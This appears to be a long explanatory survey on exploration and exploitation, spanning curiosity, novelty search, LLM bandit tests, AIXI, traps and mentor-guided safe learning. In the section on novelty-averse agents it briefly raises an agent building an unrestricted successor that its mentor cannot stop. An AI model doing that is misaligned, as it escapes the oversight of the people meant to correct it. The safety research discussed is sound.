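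Bostrom defends Duplication mainly by considering pain. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no suffering, and torturing someone would do no additional harm if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed somewhere. The universe may be infinite, in which case random processes almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever we do. Under Unification, we could then never cause any pain or pleasure that wouldn't have existed anyway.

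Unification would also make it hard to learn from observation in an infinite universe. The temperature of the cosmic background radiation is about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, but in such a universe some observers will mistakenly measure 3.1. We can normally trust our own measurement because far more observers get the right answer than the wrong one. Bostrom argues that if identical experiences counted only once, correct readings would no longer be more common than mistaken ones.

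The only explicit defender of Unification Bostrom found was the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. A surgeon swaps them piece by piece until each brain's matter is where the other's used to be. If you were one of them, there would be no step at which you crossed the table, yet you would end up on the other side. Zuboff concludes that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there could still be two streams of experience throughout, whatever the thought experiment implies about who you are.

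If Unification were true, a cheesecake-eater that valued experiences would gain nothing from an exact repetition. But it could avoid this problem by making a tiny change to each experience, such as a different shade for one pixel in a video game. An eater that remembered its earlier meals might never have exactly the same experience twice anyway. An agent that valued the number of cheesecakes, rather than anyone's experiences, would have no reason to care whether experiences repeated.

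Duplication implies that a repetition is a further experience, but it could still be worth less than the first. Anyone who believes this about pleasure has to explain why it doesn't also apply to pain, since few people would think a second identical torture less bad because it was a repeat. One explanation is that the repeated pleasure is as valuable as the first, but the repetition lacks other goods, such as discovery.

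An infinite universe is also a problem for an agent that values variety. If an experience is new only when nobody anywhere has ever had it, then probably nothing anyone does is new. The agent would have to judge novelty within something smaller, such as one life or one civilisation.

Bostrom returns to the value of repetition in *Deep Utopia*, a book about life after technology has solved most practical problems. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* quotes, he suggests that a person might exhaust what is interesting in Shakespeare after a few decades of study, but that a nice cup of tea is "quite renewable". The 162,330th cup, on the drinker's 200th birthday, may be worth no less than an earlier one. On this view, repeating a pleasure can make sense even for someone who also values discovery.

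In another passage, quoted by steve.blog (2024), Bostrom predicts that objective interestingness will probably peak around the development of machine superintelligence. It might stay very high for a decade or so, then fall far below the level of even fairly stagnant periods of human history, because the most important discoveries may already have been made. The blog's author thinks this forecast is plainly false. If Bostrom is right, an agent that values important discoveries for their own sake will eventually find few left to make.

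## Does exploring well require a built-in desire for novelty?

An agent that wants the best cheesecake has to explore, even if it places no value on novelty for its own sake. People explore partly because they get curious or bored. A machine may need something similar, or it may be able to explore just as well by working out when new information is worth what it has to give up.

### Calculating the value of a surprise

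In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares separates three things people call curiosity: a pleasure we value for its own sake, a drive evolution gave us, and a set of behaviours that help us understand the world. An effective AI needs the behaviours, such as noticing surprises and investigating them until it can explain them, but that doesn't mean it needs the drive or the pleasure.

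One objection is that nobody can calculate the value of a discovery they can't foresee. Someone who digs up an odd-looking patch of dirt out of curiosity may find buried treasure they had no particular reason to expect. Soares and Yudkowsky answer in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent* that a mind could treat "information that is later valuable for non-obvious reasons" as a category and learn from experience where such information tends to turn up. It might always investigate a strange squawking in the bathroom, but investigate discoloured ground only when doing so takes little effort.

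For example, suppose an agent has dug up 1,000 discoloured patches at random and found things worth 300 on average under four of them. Digging has yielded an average of 1.2 per patch, so the agent should dig up the next patch if this costs less than 1.2, even if it has no idea what might be underneath. This method works less well for very rare discoveries, where the agent again has to rely mostly on its prior beliefs.

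Human curiosity also relies on something like prior beliefs, which evolved long before science existed. Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that those beliefs are still well tuned. People found it satisfying to explain lightning as Thor's anger, while the real explanation often bores students even though it is far more useful. Soares and Yudkowsky think an AI that began with a curiosity drive might replace it with a calculation, which wouldn't distract it with useless puzzle games. Enjoying discovery wouldn't give such an AI a further reason to explore, just as enjoying opening car doors wouldn't make anyone better at buying groceries.

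### Can a learning system do without the drive?

The exact calculation is usually impossible. The Gittins index makes it manageable for independent options that don't change, but most actions also change what the agent can do next. With four possible actions at each step and two possible observations after each, twenty steps have about 10^18 possible histories. An agent that can't examine them all needs a shortcut, and a reward for finding new things is a simple one.

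This shows that the agent needs some shortcut, but the shortcut could be a rule, such as Soares and Yudkowsky's rule about patches of ground, rather than a desire. One reader of Soares's post raises a stronger objection, accepting that a superintelligence could plan its way to curious behaviour but asking how a machine would become that intelligent. A curiosity drive gives a learning system something to practise on when its main goal provides little feedback. On this view, developers will probably build one in, although a system that had learned to plan well might no longer need it.

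Another reader argues that a system will learn to explore if exploring increases its reward, and otherwise won't. Curiosity increases reward only if the environment contains things that are unpredictable but learnable, and the agent remembers what it learns, can use it, and lives long enough to benefit. Machines may not face the same conditions as animals. A kitten has to learn to pounce by playing, but a robot cat could start with a copy of another robot's trained network.

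Robots that pool their experience could even explore well without any individual being curious. Each robot could act on one hypothesis about the world, regardless of contrary evidence, until it succeeded or was destroyed, and the result would be used to update the shared model. This is Thompson sampling spread across a population.

Reward can teach a system to explore only if the system sometimes gets the reward. If a reward requires twenty correct moves in a row and there are four possible moves each time, an agent that moves at random succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. Designers often deal with this by also rewarding signs of progress, but those signs can be misleading.

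### Searching without the objective

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, used an algorithm to evolve small neural networks that controlled simulated robots as they tried to find their way through a maze. In the usual version, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the goal. The correct route first led away from the goal, so the algorithm favoured robots that drove into dead ends near it.

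Their alternative, novelty search, ignored the distance to the goal and favoured robots that finished where few others had. If μ₁ to μ_k are the k nearest finishing points among those of current robots and an archive of earlier ones, the novelty of finishing at x is

ρ(x) = (dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μ_k))/k.

Once many robots have reached one part of the maze, only those that go somewhere else score well, so a robot that stops in a crowded dead end scores close to zero. The algorithm uses the goal only to stop the search when a robot reaches it.

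Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on each of two mazes, with up to 250,000 robots per run. They also tried selecting robots at random.

| Method | Medium maze: runs solved | Hard maze: runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Rewarding novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Selecting at random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 robots on average to find a solution, compared with about 56,000 when the algorithm rewarded closeness to the goal. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness was no better than selecting at random.

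But these results don't show that agents should ignore their objectives. The objective was to reach the goal, and closeness to it was only a proxy for progress. A planner that accounted for dead ends would also sometimes move away from the goal in order to reach it. Novelty search also relied on a human choice to compare robots by where they finished. If it had compared how often they turned left, it might have found robots with many different numbers of left turns without finding one that reached the goal.

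Methods that don't explicitly reward variety can also get past misleading measures of progress. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) reports solving deceptive problems by splitting the objective into parts and using lexicase selection, which compares candidates on one part at a time, in random order. A candidate that does well on one part can survive even if its overall score is poor.

Novelty search also did badly when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's outer walls. It solved this version in only 5 of 100 runs, while rewarding closeness to the goal solved it in 2 of 100. Robots could now finish somewhere new by driving out into empty space, which did not help them learn to get through the maze.

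### The screen of random images

A similar problem affects agents that are rewarded for surprise, getting more reward the worse they predict what they will see next. This usually draws them away from familiar places. But if an agent finds a screen showing random images, its predictions never improve, so it can collect the reward forever by watching. Researchers call this the noisy-TV or white-noise problem.

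One remedy, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the 1990s, is to reward the agent for improving its predictions instead of for making errors. Suppose a machine picks numbers between 0 and 100 at random. The best guess is always 50, and the average error stays at 25 however long the agent watches. Its predictions no longer improve, so the reward stops. If the numbers instead cluster around 70, the agent's error falls as it learns the pattern, and the reward continues until the agent has nothing left to learn.

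Another remedy is to have the agent predict only what its own actions affect. This helps with a screen the agent can't control, but not if the agent has a remote control and each press brings up another random image.

Peterson and Verstynen (2022), in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, measure the value of information by how much an observation changes the agent's memory. The agent stops exploring something once that change falls below a threshold they call boredom. They assume that repeated observations eventually stop changing the memory. A screen of random images may violate this assumption, because every image is new and an agent that stored them all would keep changing its memory.

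One proposal is that an agent should explore when the information it just gained, minus a boredom threshold, exceeds the reward it just received, and pursue reward otherwise. In simulated bandit problems, this rule matched or slightly beat methods that explore in order to earn more. On a problem where rewards fell for twenty steps before improving, it did much better than the other methods, which did little better than chance.

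The rule depends on how the agent weighs information against reward. If an experimenter counted rewards in cents instead of dollars, every reward would be a hundred times larger and the agent would explore much less. An agent following the rule would also sometimes explore on its last move, when it could no longer use what it learned. Calculating the value of information avoids both problems because it measures information by the reward that information is likely to bring. An agent that made this calculation correctly would therefore ignore the random screen, along with any facts it could learn but never use.

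Later systems combine the search for variety with an objective. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code and takes a programming test after each change. The system archives the agents it produces, so a version that scores poorly can still be the starting point for a better one. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends this to agents that can also rewrite the procedure for making changes.

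An archive like this gives the search varied starting points, but it doesn't require any agent to desire novelty. The Darwin Gödel Machine used fixed rules to decide which agents to keep and which to modify, and the agents couldn't change these rules.

### Boredom as a signal

Some psychologists think boredom works rather like Schmidhuber's remedy, by signalling when people have little left to learn from an activity. Geana, Wilson and colleagues tested this in *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* (2016) with a game in which students predicted numbers from a virtual machine and earned more points for closer guesses. In one version the numbers clustered around a value that players could learn, in another they were random, and in the third the screen showed the next number before the player guessed.

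Twenty students played for about fifty minutes and were paid $12 plus a bonus of up to $7, depending on their score. Each game could last up to 100 rounds, but they could leave at any time and start another, which was equally likely to be any of the three versions. They stayed longest in the games with a pattern to learn. Nobody played a full game of the version that showed the answer on the screen, although they could have scored perfectly in it.

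Leaving such a game could not earn the students more points, since no other version offered more. They gave up points to escape boredom, as we would expect if boredom is a drive in its own right and not a calculation about the current task. Geana and colleagues suggest that the drive may reflect the usual value of exploring in a world where there is much more to learn than in this game.

In a separate experiment, 25 students rated how bored they were. The version that showed the answer was the most boring, followed by the random version and then the one with a pattern. This partly fits the idea that people are bored when they can't learn, but learning alone doesn't explain why random numbers were less boring than known ones.

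*Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task* uses a different measure, the unpredictability of what people had experienced. People in that study came to avoid the more monotonous of two alternatives, and this measure helped to predict their choices. But a desire for unpredictability can't be the full explanation. Someone who wanted only unpredictability would be happy to keep watching the random games, yet Geana and colleagues' students left those about as early as the games that showed the answer.

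### Do language models settle too early?

Language models can discuss the exploration–exploitation trade-off fluently, but their behaviour in tests often doesn't match what they say. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a model to delegate arithmetic questions to one of two partners, one of which answered correctly 60 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. The model wasn't given these rates, but before each choice it was shown how often it had used each partner and how often that partner had been right.

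Choi and colleagues ran this test 30 times, with 50 choices per run, on GPT-4, GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. All three tended to settle on one partner within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one. They compared the models with an algorithm that, like Lai and Robbins's strategy, chooses the option with the highest upper confidence bound. The algorithm usually favoured the better partner while still trying the other.

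Settling on the worse partner isn't always a mistake. Even if an agent tried each partner 25 times, the worse one would do at least as well as the better one in about 28 percent of runs. Choosing wrongly also does little harm here. An agent that picked a partner at random and never switched would get 27.5 correct answers on average, while one that always chose the better partner would get 30. An agent that maximised its expected total over 50 rounds might reasonably explore less than the comparison algorithm, which is designed to keep exploring however long the task lasts.

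Other results from the same study are much harder to defend. When one partner was right only 10 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, Qwen2.5-7B often gave nearly every question to the worse one. Suppose an agent starts out considering every success rate equally likely. After seeing the worse partner answer one of ten questions correctly, it would estimate that partner's success rate at about 17 percent and an untried partner's at 50 percent. It would have a strong reason to switch even if it cared only about the next question.

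Choi and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B lacked a good strategy or couldn't carry one out. The model chose between two partners, one right 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. In 50 percent of runs, it mostly chose the worse partner during the last ten rounds. This fell to 23 percent when the prompt contained the formula for the upper confidence bound, and to zero when a calculator also worked out the values. The model could follow the strategy when given the values, but it couldn't reliably calculate them itself.

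### How to tell early settling from optimal settling

Many tests count how often a model returns to the best option. *DORA Explorer* (2026), for example, reports the share of runs in which an agent never chooses the best option during the second half of the run. A high share is a bad sign, but even an optimal agent may have a share above zero, because it sometimes abandons the best option after unlucky early results.

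*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) argues that language models explore too little, whether two options each succeed 25 percent of the time or one succeeds 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent. When the options are equal, exploring can't increase the total, though the model starts without this information. Random choices aren't necessarily informative, and making the model's choices more random didn't fix its underlying strategy.

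Fewer trials may also be reasonable if a model has other evidence about the options. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) added labels that suggested how good each option was. Models explored less with these labels, and earned more when the labels were accurate but far less when they were misleading. A Bayes-optimal agent with good reason to trust the labels would also explore less. The models erred by relying on the labels too heavily when the rewards contradicted them.

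A better test compares a model's score with that of another method given the same number of tries. *Failing to Explore* (2026) made this comparison on several interactive tasks, and the models consistently scored lower than simple methods that explored first and then exploited. In one task, the model had to find the highest point of a hidden landscape. It often found a small hill early and spent most of its remaining tries near that hill.

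Total reward is still an incomplete measure of what an agent has learned. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (Grams, Betz and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the reward an agent misses into two parts. The exploration gap is what even a perfect planner would miss with the agent's current knowledge. The exploitation gap is the rest, which the agent could have earned from what it knew. In one of the paper's examples, an agent first misses 6 points, all because of missing information. It then tries a new route and misses 12 points, but only 3 of these are due to missing information, so it has learned something useful even though its score is worse.

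They used this method in simulated mazes and grids of rooms, where they told models to explore and find valuable objects. Most models explored poorly and covered a smaller share of the larger environments. Models with stronger reasoning tended to explore better.

### What newer models do

Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, tested five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, in a simulated laboratory. There were 160,000 candidates, each a string of four letters, and most didn't work at all. A model could make 60 measurements, in 15 rounds of four. Each measurement was slightly noisy, so the model could either test a new candidate or measure a promising one again. At the end it chose one candidate and was scored only on that candidate's true value.

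This makes early settling easier to recognise. In an ordinary bandit problem, an agent that repeats an option may be exploiting it, but here repeating a measurement only increased certainty. Karim and Keon compared the models with a simple rule that tries small changes to its best candidate and re-tests that candidate a fixed number of times per round. They chose that number afterwards to suit each landscape. The table gives results for a generated landscape and for one based on measurements of a real protein.

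| | Generated: share of re-tests | Generated: final value | Protein: share of re-tests | Protein: final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Simple rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

The best possible value in both landscapes was 8.76. DeepSeek V3.1 tried an average of only 2.4 different protein candidates per run. GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well as the simple rule on the protein landscape, so poor exploration isn't a fixed property of language models. But all five models did worse than the rule on the generated landscape.

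Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem from DeepSeek. On the generated landscape, it explored about as widely as the simple rule but often chose a candidate it had measured only once, whose good reading might have been luck. Karim and Keon replayed its runs, using the last round to re-test its leading candidates, but this recovered only about a quarter of what Gemini had lost by choosing badly.

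They also tried to find out why three of the models re-tested so much. Giving the models a summary of past measurements or a description of how the landscape worked barely changed their behaviour. Giving them a list of ten promising untried candidates sharply reduced re-testing. On the protein, the list also raised the final value by more than three points for both DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models had mostly lacked good ideas about what to try next, and a stronger desire for novelty might not have supplied them.

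Karim and Keon then trained a small program from scratch by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to reward. They trained it only on other generated landscapes, yet it chose better final candidates than all five language models on the landscape from the main test. It built new candidates from its best ones and almost never re-tested them. The program learned to explore well enough from reward, as the second reader of Soares's post predicted.

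### Training models to explore

Reinforcement learning often makes a language model less exploratory because it usually rewards success on a single attempt, so finding information that would help only on the next attempt earns no reward. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on series of up to three attempts at the same task. After each failure, the model wrote notes on what it had learned, which it could read on the next attempt. The researchers usually discounted rewards by a factor of 0.6 from one attempt to the next.

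An example shows why this encourages exploration. Suppose a model has up to three attempts at a task and stops when it succeeds. It can make direct attempts, which each succeed 40 percent of the time and don't improve its later chances, or start with an exploratory attempt that succeeds 20 percent of the time but raises its chance to 80 percent on each later attempt. With a discount factor of 0.6, success on the first, second or third attempt is worth 1, 0.6 or 0.36, so the expected value is 0.60 for the direct plan and 0.63 for the exploratory plan. With a discount factor below about 0.51, the direct plan would be better.

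Jiang and colleagues compared their method with the strongest ordinary reinforcement-learning method they tested, using the same number of training attempts. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved in one attempt and within three.

| Task | Ordinary training: one attempt | Ordinary training: three | Training across attempts: one attempt | Training across attempts: three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
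| Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop, a simulated online shop | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

In Minesweeper and Webshop, the model trained across attempts did worse at first and much better later, as you would expect from an agent that gives up some immediate success for information. The model's training included no reward for novelty. A discount factor of 0.6 worked best for Sokoban and Webshop, while Minesweeper benefited from 0.9.

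The untrained model varied its behavior more than either trained model, but it solved far fewer tasks. Ordinary training removed much of this variety, while training across attempts kept more of it. Trying different things helped the model only once it had learned to use the results.

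## What if exploring, or settling, cannot be undone?

In a bandit problem, a bad try wastes only one round, so a patient agent should try long shots. In the earlier example, an option with a 0.1 chance of giving a reward of 1 in every round, and otherwise none at all, had a Gittins index of 0.92 at γ = 0.99.

Now suppose that some failures are traps, which no later action can undo, and that a trapped agent never gets any reward again. If q is the chance of success and d is the share of failures that are traps, the index becomes

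λ = q/(1 − γ(1 − q)(1 − d)).

At γ = 0.99, the index falls to 0.85 if one failure in a hundred is a trap, to 0.50 if one in ten is, and to 0.1 if every failure is. With one failure in ten a trap, the index stays below 0.53 however patient the agent is.

### An agent that considers every computable world

Much of the theory of exploring in dangerous worlds concerns AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI doesn't assume that its options will stay the same or that it can return to an earlier situation. It considers every world that a computer program could simulate and, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, gives simpler worlds exponentially more weight. A world whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's gets about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI updates these weights after each observation and always takes the action with the highest expected total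 reward. No computer could run it, but it shows what a Bayes-optimal agent might do if it assumed very little about its world.

Hutter conjectured that AIXI would eventually perform as well as possible, on average over time, in every computable world. *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (Orseau, 2010) disproved this for AIXI and for any other Bayesian agent with a fixed prior. The key step was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

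*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a simple example of how this can happen. One option always gives a reward of 1/2. The other either never gives a reward or gives 1 in every round from some unknown round onward. The agent's prior gives probability 1/2 to the first case and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to rewards starting in round i, counting from 0, so the probability is 1/4 for round 0 and 1/12 for round 1. The discount factor is 0.9.

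Cohen and colleagues show that the agent should explore early, but should never try again after a failure in round 100 or later. We can also work out the whole optimal plan, which is to try the uncertain option in rounds 1, 7 and 106, and then never again. A successful try gains 5 in discounted reward compared with staying on the safe option, and a failed one loses 0.5, so a final try is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 1 in 11. After a failure in round m, the chance that the option will ever pay is 1/(m + 3). After round 7 this is 1 in 10, just above the threshold, so the agent has to wait a long time before it is likely enough that payments have begun. After round 106 it is 1 in 109, which is too low for another try to be worthwhile.

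The chance that payments begin after round 106 is 1 in 216, and if they do, the agent never finds out. This differs from incomplete learning in simple bandits because no result was misleading, since the option really was worthless each time the agent tried it.

### A prior that prevents exploration

How simple a world is depends on the programming language used to describe it. For an agent that only makes predictions, a poor choice of language adds a limited number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a poor choice can do far more damage to an agent that acts, because the agent may never see the evidence that would correct its beliefs.

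Leike and Hutter describe a world that behaves normally while an agent follows a particular routine, but gives it no further reward once it does anything else. They call this outcome hell. The routine can be anything a program can carry out, such as always choosing the same arm of a bandit. They construct a "dogmatic" prior that gives this world 1/ε times as much weight as the agent's ordinary beliefs, where ε is a small number.

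If rewards lie between 0 and 1, leaving the routine is worth 0 in the world with the threat and at most 1 per round otherwise, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε) per round. With ε = 0.1, this is about 0.09. The agent will stick to the routine as long as it expects the routine to give more than 0.1 per round, even if another arm always gives a reward of 1.

Experience can't correct this belief, because both worlds look the same to an agent that follows the routine. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent earns a reward for each binary digit it predicts correctly. It sticks to a routine that gets one digit in three right, although random guessing would get half right. An agent that cared only about its next reward would avoid this mistake, because it would ignore future penalties.

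Leike and Hutter consider such priors unnatural, but ruling them out is difficult. One could require short programs that translate between the agent's language and a standard one. But with ε = 0.1, the dogmatic language needs only about four extra bits to run ordinary programs, and the translation in the other direction is also short if the routine is simple. The requirement also doesn't specify which language should be the standard.

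An agent with this prior may be right to act on it. If the threat is real, following the routine is the best thing the agent can do, and it can't test the threat safely.

### Why long-run optimality requires trying everything

One response is to demand that the agent explore more. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, call an agent asymptotically optimal if it eventually does as well as possible in every world it considers. Let V* be the highest expected discounted reward available from the agent's current situation, and V the amount the agent's own policy would earn from there. Strong asymptotic optimality requires that

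V* − V → 0

as time passes. The weak version requires only that the average of this gap over time approaches zero, so the agent can keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare enough. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic agent can meet the strong standard in all computable worlds if its discounting is computable. Later work found a randomised agent, called Inq, that can.

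Both versions compare the agent with the best it could do from where it is now. An agent that walks into an inescapable hell therefore counts as optimal from then on, because no other policy would do better there. This standard is weaker than low regret, because regret compares the agent with the best it could have done from the start.

Even this weaker standard requires dangerous exploration. A co-author of the 2020 paper wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful.

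A strongly asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump. Suppose it has jumped n times and nothing good has happened. Some computable world matches everything it has seen, but gives the maximum reward forever after jump n + 1. If the agent never jumps again, it will always fall short of the best possible result in that world. So it must jump again, and the same argument applies after every jump.

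Cohen and colleagues prove that such an agent will try every computable plan of every finite length infinitely often, starting from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. They assume that the agent's real prospects never approach the maximum reward, because otherwise the imagined world would offer no improvement. They prove a similar result under the weak standard for situations that make up a lasting share of the agent's time.

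Suppose one of these plans has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it. The agent's chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is at most about 1 in 22,000, and its chance of surviving is zero if it keeps trying forever. It can avoid destruction only if it loses the opportunity to carry out the plan. Cohen and colleagues therefore conclude that the agent will be either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it can no longer destroy itself.

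So the agent won't necessarily fall into every trap. It may miss one that it has only one chance to enter, or one that somebody blocks off. "Incapacitated" can also be too strong a word. The paper defines a danger as inaccessible if the chance of triggering it keeps falling towards zero, which could happen because the agent's surroundings have become safer. But an agent that relies on this depends on luck or on somebody else's precautions.

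AIXI can avoid this fate because it may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, a choice Cohen and colleagues call reasonable. Other researchers treat AIXI's lack of exploration as a problem to fix. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding a method such as Thompson sampling, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) recommends that a variant of AIXI take random actions at a constant rate. These changes bring the agent closer to long-run optimality, but they can lead it into traps. An agent that never stops acting at random will eventually try every short sequence of actions, including any fatal ones that remain available.

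### Exploring with a mentor

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The first try is final, so no learning method can guarantee a good result without prior knowledge or help.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor choose its actions. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor. Under its prior, it has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of handing over control eventually falls to zero. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and may do better.

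They tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid where each square had a one in five chance of being a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 in every later round. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than both its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to its mentor in about 7 percent of rounds. Exploring this way is as safe as the mentor's own behavior, but Mentee could still make a fatal mistake while exploiting, if it wrongly applied what it had learned to an unfamiliar situation.

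*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) had already shown that an agent can achieve low regret despite traps by occasionally delegating actions to an advisor, but the proof covers only a finite number of possible worlds, situations and actions. For more general settings, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an agent must either constantly ask a mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The exception is when the mentor's way of acting is simple enough that the agent could learn it if mistakes were harmless.

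The 2025 paper extends this exception to agents that must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. The agent asks for help when its situation is unlike any it has seen, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar situations. Its average regret and the share of rounds in which it asks for help both approach zero, even if it never sees the same situation twice.

However, learning can be extremely slow. If n numbers describe each situation, the regret bound over T rounds grows like T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Halving the bound on average regret per round takes 16 times as many rounds when n = 1, and about four million times as many when n = 10.

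Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, instead make the agent averse to novelty. Its actual rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. Once the agent regularly earns high rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and, according to its prior, much to lose. Suppose it earns 0.9 per round and is considering a plan that it believes would yield 1 per round forever with probability 0.999 and −L per round forever otherwise. The plan has a lower expected reward than its current routine if L is above 99.

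A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected reward per round falls to −1 or below. Mentors also take over at random, so that the agent can learn from them. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor nearly all the time. They also prove that, if L is large enough, the agent will never cause an event that a short program can recognise unless a mentor has caused it first. Each extra bit in the program doubles the L required.

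The random takeovers become rarer, but only slowly. In round t, a takeover begins with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts (ln t)/(6(1 − γ)) rounds. At γ = 0.99, mentors would still have control about 70 percent of the time around the millionth round, and about 4 percent around the trillionth.

This agent also avoids good surprises, so it might never reach an outcome that requires more skill than any mentor had. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the same restrictions, which the mentor might be unable to stop. Like AIXI, the agent cannot be computed exactly.

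### The value of waiting

Both exploring and settling can be irreversible. If the cheesecake-eater turns every remaining galaxy into lemon cheesecake, it can't use them for a better recipe it discovers later. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied a similar choice, whether to develop a natural area, and showed that preserving the area has extra value when its owner may learn more before deciding.

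For example, suppose a valley's owner can build on it now, or preserve it for one period and then decide whether to build. Building yields 60 in each period from then on and can't be undone. Preserving the valley yields 40 in the first period. In the second, it yields 130 if the valley contains a valuable plant and 10 if it doesn't. These cases are equally likely, and the owner will learn which is true before the second period.

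| | First period | Second period, with the plant | Second period, without it | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Preserve for good | 40 | 130 | 10 | 110 |
| Wait, then decide | 40 | 130 | 60 | 135 |

If the owner had to make a final choice now, building would be better by 10. But waiting is better still, because the owner can then keep the valley if it contains the plant and build if it doesn't. This holds even if the owner doesn't dislike risk, since the comparison uses only expected totals.

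Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines the quasi-option value as the gain from learning, assuming that the owner waits. An owner who waited but learned nothing would keep the valley, for an expected total of 110, so the quasi-option value is 25. Building now is worthwhile only if its advantage over never building exceeds this value plus any gain from being able to build later without new information. Here the advantage is 10 and the further gain is zero, so the owner should wait. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* instead uses the term for the net gain from waiting over the best immediate choice, which is 15.

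Waiting isn't always best. If building yielded 80 in the first period, the owner should build now, because doing so would be worth 140. The owner should also build now if waiting carried more than about a 16 percent chance of losing the valley and everything it could yield in the second period. The OECD notes that climate policy involves risks on both sides, since money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, but the damage done by warming while governments wait may be irreversible too.

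There is little evidence about how much waiting is worth in practice. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which the value of waiting mattered much less than more ordinary questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. But in a survey of 158 people about improving a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing immediately instead of waiting a year to learn more was over 75 percent of what people would pay for the improvement.

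The cheesecake-eater would have a strong reason to wait. It doesn't discount the future, so it could turn matter into cheesecake only as it needed it. Even if waiting wasted a trillionth of its matter, it would be worthwhile if the agent had more than a one-in-a-billion chance of learning how to make the remaining cheesecakes 0.1% better. It might learn this just by eating the cheesecakes it had already made. So even when an agent should stop searching, it may be wrong to commit everything at once.

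### Committing a civilisation's future

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing, should care more about safety than about how soon humanity settles other galaxies. During any delay, the stars in those galaxies burn energy that could have supported vast numbers of happy lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a delay of ten million years would lose at most about one percent of what they could support. Reducing the risk of losing the whole future by one percentage point would do more good than avoiding that delay. The conclusion is weaker for someone who cares mainly about people alive today, since they would die during a long delay.

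Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), discuss a further reason for delay: humanity may not yet know what to do with the future. They describe a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what kind of future would be best before committing to one. If the usable future lasts a billion years, ten thousand years of reflection would take only a hundred-thousandth of it. It would be worthwhile if it made the rest of the future even slightly more than a hundred-thousandth better.

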